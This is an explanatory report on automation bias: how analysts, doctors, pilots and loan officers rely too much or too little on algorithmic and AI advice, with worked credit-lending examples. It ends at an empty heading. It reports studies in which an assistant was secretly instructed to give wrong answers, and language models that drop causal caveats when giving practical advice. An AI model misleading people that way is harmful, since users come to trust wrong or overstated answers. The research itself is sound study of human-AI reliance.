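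In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) came close to such a test with 288 students at Osaka University. The students saw a year of prices for an unnamed stock and forecast its price 30 days ahead, then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. The researchers told some students that the algorithm's average error was 4.9 per cent and others that it was 18.4 per cent. Students who had not practised the task moved 52 per cent of the way towards the good algorithm and 47 per cent of the way towards the bad one, which made their forecasts worse. This does not prove anchoring, because moving about halfway is also reasonable for someone who has no idea how good her own forecasts are.

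### The cost of checking

Suppose a credit model is wrong in one file out of 50, and an officer's full check takes 20 minutes per file and finds four out of five errors. She then has to work for about 21 hours, on average, to find one error. At £50 an hour, that costs the bank about £1,040, which is well worth spending if the error would have led to a £60,000 loss. But the officer falls behind with her files. If the model improves to one error in 100 files, finding each error takes her twice as long, so she has more reason to skip the check.

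Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of a smaller amount of extra work. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. Half of the workers only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right values.

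Workers who had to type the right value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the planted errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this result in the *International AI Safety Report*. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

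Whether the extra effort did harm therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of any tool a firm would buy. With a more accurate tool, more of the mistakes would be rejections of correct figures, and a typing requirement might even help. An auditor would still probably accept several false alarms to catch one badly misstated asset.

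Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as a changed digit and about 77 per cent of those where the AI had supposedly read the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. An accountant would do better on this last group, but other errors would be similarly hard for her to catch, such as a valuation that is arithmetically correct but assumes an unrealistic rent. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the workers would have been more accurate alone.

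### Evidence counted twice

An analyst who checks the data can still go wrong if she doesn't know which data the model has used. Suppose 1 per cent of a bank's borrowers default, so the odds of default are 1 to 99. Late payments to suppliers are three times as common among borrowers who will default as among those who won't. A model that uses late payments therefore raises the odds for a borrower who pays late to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent.

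The credit officer sees the model's estimate of 3 per cent, opens the file and notices the late payments. If she doesn't know that the model has already used them, she may triple the odds again, to 9 to 99, or about 8 per cent. On a loan that earns £3,000 or loses £60,000, as in the earlier example, lending is worthwhile at any default probability below about 4.8 per cent. She therefore refuses a good loan because she counted the late payments twice, although her refusal looks like independence from the model.

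The evidence that people make this mistake is indirect. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Balakrishnan and colleagues found that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. The pump analyst would do this if she moved her estimate halfway towards the model's for every company, whether or not she had visited its factory. To avoid this, she needs a list of the model's inputs.

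### Borrowed confidence

A model's answer can also make people more confident in their own answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, which is about 25 percentage points better and 14 points worse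 than working alone (the abstract gives the loss as 15). Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

Participants opened the assistant on only about half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. If the wrong answers harmed only the participants who looked at them, those participants lost about 27 points. The 80 per cent figure overstates deference, though, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

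In the study, deferring to the AI assistant helped on average, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. People with access got about 51 per cent of questions right, against 46 per cent for those without. This qualifies the account of the study by Wharton Executive Education (2026), which locates the danger in deference to AI rather than in AI itself. On these figures, access helps as long as the assistant is right on more than about 36 per cent of questions. Still, people with access would have got about 58 per cent right if the assistant's wrong answers had done no harm.

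In the first experiment, which measured confidence once for the whole test, average confidence was 77 per cent with the assistant and 65 per cent without it. The third experiment measured confidence after every question. Confidence was again higher with the assistant, by about 5 points, and did not differ significantly between questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong. People's more confident answers were still more often correct. An analyst who feels surer after consulting a model has more reason to trust her answer only if the model is usually right.

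One of the other two experiments set a 30-second limit, which lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). This is some evidence that hurry alone does not cause deference, although a time limit on one question is different from having several tasks at once. In the third experiment, paying people for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers they overrode from 20 to 42 per cent. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers. The feedback may therefore have mattered more than the money, but credit officers and auditors rarely get feedback that quickly.

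Language models may add to overconfidence by leaving out caveats. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models made that limit clear in 92 to 100 per cent of answers to academic requests, but in only 7 to 18 per cent of answers to requests for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caveat in at least 71 per cent of cases for every model. The study did not test readers, but an analyst who asks what to do about a stock will presumably see fewer warnings than one who asks what the data prove.

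### The career risk of an override

An analyst may follow a model that she suspects is wrong because, if she overrides it and it turns out to be right, she alone is to blame. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can say that she used the firm's approved tool, and the people who built it share the blame.

Suppose an analyst gets four times as much blame for wrongly overriding a model as for following a wrong recommendation, and no credit for being right. If p is the probability that the model is wrong, her expected blame is p if she follows it and 4 × (1 − p) if she overrides it, so she minimizes blame by overriding only when p is above 0.8. If both mistakes harm the firm equally, the firm is better off if she overrides whenever p is above 0.5. When she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is wrong, she therefore follows it anyway. Teaching her about automation bias would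 not change her decision, because she has made no error in reasoning.

Having to explain a decision can also make people more careful. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, expect managers to analyse information more critically when they are under more pressure to justify a judgement to an evaluator. Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is. The effect may depend on whether an analyst has to explain every decision or only those that override the model. There is less evidence on career concerns than on the earlier steps, because an experiment that pays participants a few dollars can't reproduce the fear of losing a job.

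### Weight of advice

For numerical forecasts, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

If an analyst's own estimate is $2.00, the model's is $2.40 and she publishes $2.30, the weight she gave the model is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its number.

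Whether a given weight on the model is overreliance depends on how large the analyst's errors are relative to the model's. The pump analyst's errors were twice as large as the model's, so a weight of 0.75 would have been close to the ideal of 0.8 for unrelated errors. If her errors had been half as large as the model's, the ideal weight would have been 0.2, and 0.75 would have been serious overreliance.

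The measure works only if the analyst records an estimate before she sees the model's. It is unreliable when the two estimates are close. If they differ by 2 cents, rounding her final estimate by a cent changes the weight by 0.5. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 could come from a team in which every analyst moves halfway to the model's estimate or from one in which half the analysts copy the model and half ignore it.

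In Tse and colleagues' experiment, some students first practised on ten stocks and learned that their own average error was about 8 per cent. They gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.44 and the bad one 0.17. If we treat the average errors as typical errors and assume they were unrelated, the right weights would have been about 0.74 and 0.16. By that standard, the students relied too little on the good algorithm and almost exactly the right amount on the bad one.

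The bad algorithm still made the students' forecasts worse, probably because its errors were correlated with theirs. An unexpected jump in a share price makes nearly every forecast too low. If the students' error is 8 per cent and the algorithm's is 18 per cent, the best weight on the algorithm falls to zero once the correlation reaches about 0.44. The students had noticed that the algorithm was less accurate than they were but still gave it some weight, perhaps out of politeness or caution. For the good algorithm, the researchers found that more reliance would not have improved accuracy significantly, so a weight well below the theoretical ideal may reduce accuracy only slightly.

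### Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice

When a decision is yes or no, researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice, so they count how often people accept it when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Suppose an analyst makes 200 calls on whether companies will beat last year's earnings, with advice from a model that is right in 170 of them.

| | Model right (170 calls) | Model wrong (30 calls) |
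|---|---|---|
| She follows the model | 160 correct | 24 wrong |
| She overrides the model | 10 wrong | 6 correct |

She gets 166 calls right, or 83 per cent, while the model alone gets 85 per cent. She accepts 94 per cent of the model's correct advice and 80 per cent of its incorrect advice. Of her 34 mistakes, 24 come from overreliance and 10 from underreliance, so simply telling her to trust the model more, or less, would address only part of the problem.

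Her overall acceptance rate of 92 per cent does not show any of this. If she had picked her 16 overrides at random, she could have expected only about 159 correct calls. She has some ability to spot the model's mistakes, but not enough to make overriding worthwhile when all mistakes count equally. But if the calls were loan decisions and all 16 overrides were refusals, she could have avoided six losses of £60,000 each and given up ten profits of £3,000 each. The overrides would then have gained the bank £330,000, even though they lowered her accuracy.

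An analyst who accepts wrong advice is not always deferring to the model, because she might have made the same mistake alone. For a stricter measure, researchers record her first judgement and count only the cases in which she changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who called such cases negative consultations. The measure does not capture errors of omission, since they involve no advice to accept.

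*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly counted people who switched to an AI's wrong identification after first choosing a different one. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the American public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Such comparisons depend on how often the advice is right. The analyst with 200 calls accepted more wrong recommendations than she rejected right ones. But if the model had been right in 198 calls and her acceptance rates had stayed the same, she would have rejected about 12 right recommendations and accepted about 2 wrong ones.

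### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for their finding that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform humans. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

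The studies disagree partly because their participants had seen different things. Tse and colleagues point out that in the control condition of one of Dietvorst's own experiments, people relied more on algorithms than on other people. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes seems to be a large part of why people rely on it less. But in Beck and colleagues' study, workers who started with three wrong figures were no more sceptical of the next seven, possibly because nobody told them that the first three were wrong.

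Measured reliance on an algorithm also depends on what it is compared with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another adviser's. That may only reflect a general reluctance to take advice. Tse and colleagues found that students relied less on a good algorithm after learning that it had beaten them, and called this algorithm aversion. But their study had no human adviser for comparison, and they suggest another explanation, which is that the students had done better than they expected.

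Whether people defer to a model also depends on the task. MIT Sloan (2025) notes that people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, yet readily turn to AI over human experts to forecast stock trends. To explain such differences, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and their co-authors pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than humans and personal treatment seems unnecessary. If so, a credit officer is likely to accept a model's estimate more readily for a standard mortgage than for a loan to a restaurant owner with unusual circumstances. Because the ratings came from coders and not from the participants, the pattern is better evidence about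 which kinds of tasks lead people to favour AI than about what the participants were thinking.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a slight aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person dealing with AI would respond less favourably than one dealing with a human about 56 per cent of the time. They also found that responses depended heavily on context, were changing quickly, and often reflected how researchers had studied them. The average covers two decades, so it is a poor guide to how an analyst treats a model in 2026.

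Algorithm aversion and appreciation describe whether people prefer advice from a person or an algorithm, which is separate from how well they use it. Suppose people give an algorithm's forecast a weight of 0.45 and the same forecast from a person 0.35, when its accuracy justifies 0.8. They show algorithm appreciation but still rely on the algorithm too little. A firm that wants better decisions needs to compare its analysts' reliance with the model's accuracy more than it needs to know whether they would have preferred a human adviser.

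Studies of lay people probably overstate how much experts overrely on models. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who forecast regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work. Several of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the task. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts too. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they were not similarly more willing to accept right advice. A low acceptance rate among experienced analysts may mean that they spot the model's errors, or only that they prefer their own numbers.

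## Automation bias in pilots, doctors and other experts

Researchers first tested automation bias in flight simulators. They planted errors in a computer's advice and gave people reliable instruments that contradicted it. Later studies gave doctors wrong computer diagnoses, some real and some invented for the study. Trained professionals are a better guide than online volunteers to how an analyst might behave, but cockpits and clinics differ from banks in ways that affect how far the findings apply.

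### Flight simulators

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

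Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them more careful, and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. If credit officers do the same, a written explanation of why an officer followed a model is weak evidence that she checked the file.

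To measure the effect of automation, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

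| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, because the aid was usually right. On these figures, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.52 when it failed. If students behaved the same way at other failure rates, it would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five.

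The students deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. In the report's correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors themselves, although Skitka summarises the correlations as showing the opposite.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce errors, which is discouraging for a bank that relies on a second signature. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not watching full time, but a second signatory at a bank is usually busy too. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction did not reduce errors either. Students who were taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions,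 compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Computer advice in medicine

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, in which the rate of negative consultations, where wrong advice overturns a right answer, ranged from 6 to 11 per cent across medical fields. It also cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical decision 26 per cent more likely. Doctors who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong with such advice.

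The 6 to 11 per cent is far below the students' 65 per cent, partly because negative consultations are a stricter measure. Doctors who commit to an answer first may also be more inclined to defend it.

Some of the evidence comes from patient care rather than simulations. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases patients received drugs they did not need.

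### Radiologists reading mammograms

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying the findings of breast scans. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

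| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did about as well as the others when the system's suggestion was right and much better when it was wrong, so they were not just ignoring the system. But they still misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

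The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, in which case the radiologists would have scored below 80 per cent without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A real system that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans would probably soon lose its users' trust.

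A newer study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers examined 60 cases alone, then again with the tool six weeks later. The tool missed 14 cancers. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these when working alone but only 39 per cent with the tool.

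Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers examined these cases slightly less closely. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Together, that is about 10 per cent less time spent looking closely, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in detection. The readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

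The same readers resisted the tool's false alarms. In cases where it wrongly flagged an area as suspicious, they correctly decided against a recall 39 per cent of the time with the tool and 21 per cent without it. They may simply have become more reluctant to recall patients in the second round, which would lower both cancer detection and unnecessary recalls without any deference to the AI. Their readings of the cancers that the tool did mark would help to distinguish this explanation from deference. If they did defer, the tool's omissions are more dangerous than its false alarms, because a mark on the screen at least gives readers a reason to look again.

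### Doctors using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half received error-free ones.

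Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The 28-point gap overstates the harm from the errors, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 75 per cent on the three cases, and those with good advice scored 85 per cent. Ten of the 28 points would then come from the lack of good advice, and 18 from the errors. All the doctors in the trial had received the training, so it may have reduced the harm even though it did not prevent it.

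A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the result suggests that some doctors can correct wrong advice if a warning shows them which cases to check.

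Doctors seem to cope better with errors that arise naturally. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented facts, in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses. They caught most of these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. The 6.5 per cent figure comes from their own reports, so it may omit inventions they missed. They also described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, whereas the errors in the Pakistani trial were designed to matter.

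### Time pressure and anchoring among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit.

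The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers also counted how often the experts correctly placed an image above or below 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert switched from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction, while a right prediction corrected an expert in only 29. A credit model could similarly make officers' estimates of default more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions near the bank's cut-off.

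The researchers divide the 38 switches by the 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This is too low as a measure of susceptibility, because the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI was right and no harmful switch was possible. But people rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

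Harmful switches were equally common with and without the time limit, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied this widely, chance could easily produce such a gap. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general is stronger. Average reliance, on a scale much like the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

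Some earlier studies cited in the paper found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a long day's caseload. This evidence supports saying only that an analyst with six companies reporting on one evening will probably lean somewhat more on the model.

Across all the images, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the experts' final estimates, and their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The researchers treat this as evidence of anchoring. Poor predictions also influenced the experts, though less than good ones did, and this is better evidence of anchoring than the weights are.

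More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so those with over 15 years were about 0.18 lower on the scale than those with under five. But only two participants were in the lowest band, and the measure does not distinguish resisting wrong advice from ignoring right advice. The mammography experiment is stronger evidence that experience protects against automation bias, because it reported the two separately.

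### Experts who rely too little

Some doctors rely on models too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access gained about an eighth of what they could have gained by copying its answers.

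Some of the doctors may have distrusted the model, and others may have received poor answers because they asked it poor questions. The trial shows that the doctors did not benefit from the model, but it is weaker evidence about how they treated the good advice they received.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied that question more directly with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, then compared their judgements with those that would make the best use of the same information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the scan, the same double-counting mistake the credit officer made with the late payments. The researchers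 concluded that, because of these errors, a hospital should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Studies can find both overreliance and underreliance in the same profession because they test different things. The mammography experiment measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave the AI's advice with the weight they should have given it. A radiologist who always moves halfway towards the AI's estimate will seem too trusting in an experiment full of wrong advice and too stubborn in one where the AI is usually better than she is.

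The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker automation bias among experts doing their own work, but it compared only 13 studies, nine with evidence of the bias and four without. It suggests that much of the reported bias comes from participants with no reason to check. This is plausible, but a small study can easily miss a real bias. The mammography results also show that experts can be badly misled on their own task when a system makes frequent errors after they have come to trust it.

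### What carries over to finance

None of these experiments included financial professionals, so any comparison with finance is an inference from how the jobs differ. The table lists the main differences in typical cases.

| | Pilot | Radiologist | Sell-side analyst | Credit officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the truth is known | Within minutes | Weeks after a recall, perhaps years after a missed cancer | Within months | Over years, and never for a rejected applicant |
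| What can contradict wrong advice | Reliable instruments | Signs on the scan, then further tests | Data that shift the odds | Data that shift the odds |
| Who bears the cost of an error | Everyone on board, including the pilot | The patient | Investors, and the analyst's reputation | The bank, or a sound borrower it rejects |

The simulator students had gauges that proved the aid wrong, whereas the pump analyst has unsold inventories, which make a bad year more likely but do not prove an optimistic forecast wrong. Even a default does not show that a model was wrong to predict a 4 per cent chance of one. Wrong forecasts are therefore harder to spot in finance, and it is harder to say afterwards that following one was a mistake. The closest equivalent to a false engine-fire alarm is a fault that an analyst could verify, such as a model that uses last year's debts as this year's.

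This uncertainty may also increase deference. The survey notes that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, as analysts and lenders do. But many of those studies used online workers, so it is hard to tell whether the difficulty of prediction or the participants' lack of interest caused the bias.

Analysts find it difficult to learn when to trust a model because, unlike a pilot who can check a fire alarm against five other indicators and learn something definite every time, they get slow and noisy results. Suppose an analyst follows 15 companies and sees 60 quarterly results a year, and her model correctly predicts whether earnings will rise or fall 60 per cent of the time. Over 60 unrelated results, luck alone would typically move the success rate of a coin toss about 6.5 percentage points from 50 per cent, so after a year she still could not be confident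 that the model was better than a coin.

Wrong advice was also common in the experiments: 12 per cent of events in the simulator, 30 per cent of suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A credit model with a serious fault in one file out of 50 would cause far fewer errors in total. It is uncertain whether officers would catch a larger or smaller share of them. They would have less reason to distrust the model, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people watch automation less closely when they are busy, which suggests that many errors would get through.

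A model that improves the average decision can still lose a bank money if the rare mistakes it causes are expensive. Every event in the simulator counted equally, so the aid helped as long as it failed on fewer than one event in five. In the lending example, a bad loan costs £60,000 and a good one earns £3,000. If each mistake the aid caused cost 20 times as much as each mistake it prevented, it would have to fail on fewer than about one event in 80 to help. The exact figure means little, because it assumes that people would behave the same way in lending as the students did in the simulator.

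There is little evidence that pilots check more carefully than credit officers do, even though pilots would die in a crash and credit officers lose none of their own money on a bad loan. The pilots were tested in simulators, where their lives were not at risk, and holding them accountable did not significantly change how they performed.

Experience is likely to protect financial professionals less evenly than it protects radiologists. A sell-side analyst who has covered pump makers for 20 years has seen about 80 quarterly results for each company and may well recognise an implausible forecast. But an auditor with as much experience may have had little feedback to learn from.

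## Experiments with loan officers, auditors and bank advisers

A few research teams have studied finance professionals directly, most through experiments and one through a lender's records. The experiments mainly varied how freely people could depart from a model or where its advice seemed to come from. Researchers in the simulator and mammography studies planted errors in the advice, but none of these teams did, so their work can detect underreliance more easily than overreliance.

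### Freedom to depart from a credit model

The largest experiment, reported in *Machine + Man* (2019), involved 428 companies that lend to other businesses by selling them goods on credit. Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a firm that scores the customers of such suppliers. Its neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time, and the firm turns that estimate into a recommended credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many for its staff to study one by one.

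At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended credit line, and they could move it up or down if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Among suppliers with the slider, the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew 18 per cent more than in the other group. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 per cent more in their portfolios than in the others'. The chance that a debt would end up with a collection agency also fell more, though the size of that effect is less clear.

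Nearly all of the benefit came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. The suppliers seem to have used soft information, since they had more often written notes about the customers on whom they departed furthest from the model. One note records that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given him 45 days' credit from the start.

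Before they had the slider, these suppliers probably relied too much on the model when assessing obscure customers. Automation bias may not have been the cause, because many suppliers had to attach the model's report to each credit decision, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. The slider let suppliers change the report itself. A firm's approval process can cause overreliance even if its staff doubt the model.

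Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. Orders also rose 68 per cent more in the slider group, so Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers accepted more risk to win sales. If so, the suppliers were pursuing a goal that the model ignored, and their departures from the model were not mistakes. But such a large difference is hard to believe over a few months in which total lending did not change, and the order data include customers' own projections.

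The experiment compares suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, rather than people with a machine. On average, lending differed from the recommendation by 62 per cent, so even suppliers without the slider had some freedom. The system did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. They also did not register in advance which kinds of customers they would compare, so the finding about social media is less certain than the average effect. Costello sat on the scoring firm's advisory board.

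### Scores that made committees work harder

Discretion is useful only if people still use their judgment, and seeing a score might tempt them to stop. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, tested for this effect at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose average loan was below $1,300. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists discussed each application. For four months in eight branches, the study randomized, at the start of each discussion, whether the committee would receive a computer's estimate of the applicant's default risk.

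Committees with a score spent about 46 seconds longer on each application than the usual 4.7 minutes, mostly on applications that were slow to assess anyway. Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11 per cent of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the officer out for more information. The score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. Average loan size and the default rate did not change significantly, so the committees decided harder cases without any obvious loss of quality.

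In one version of the experiment, the committee had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards. The share of applications on which the committee reached a decision rose by 3.9 percentage points before it saw the score, and by 5.2 points in total. About three-quarters of the effect therefore came before the committee had any new information, although the two estimates are too imprecise to establish the exact fraction.

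Paravisini and Schoar's explanation is that the loan officer usually knows more about the applicant than her colleagues do, and that she has less scope to give them a vague or slanted account if a score is about to appear. Accountability did not significantly change the pilots' performance in simulators, but a score that arrives within minutes may be harder to ignore.

The committees never received a wrong score, so the experiment can't show whether they gave the score too much or too little weight. It is good evidence that a score does not automatically make people careless, at least in the first four months. However, research assistants were timing the meetings, which may have made the committees more careful than usual.

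### Officers who overrule an AI

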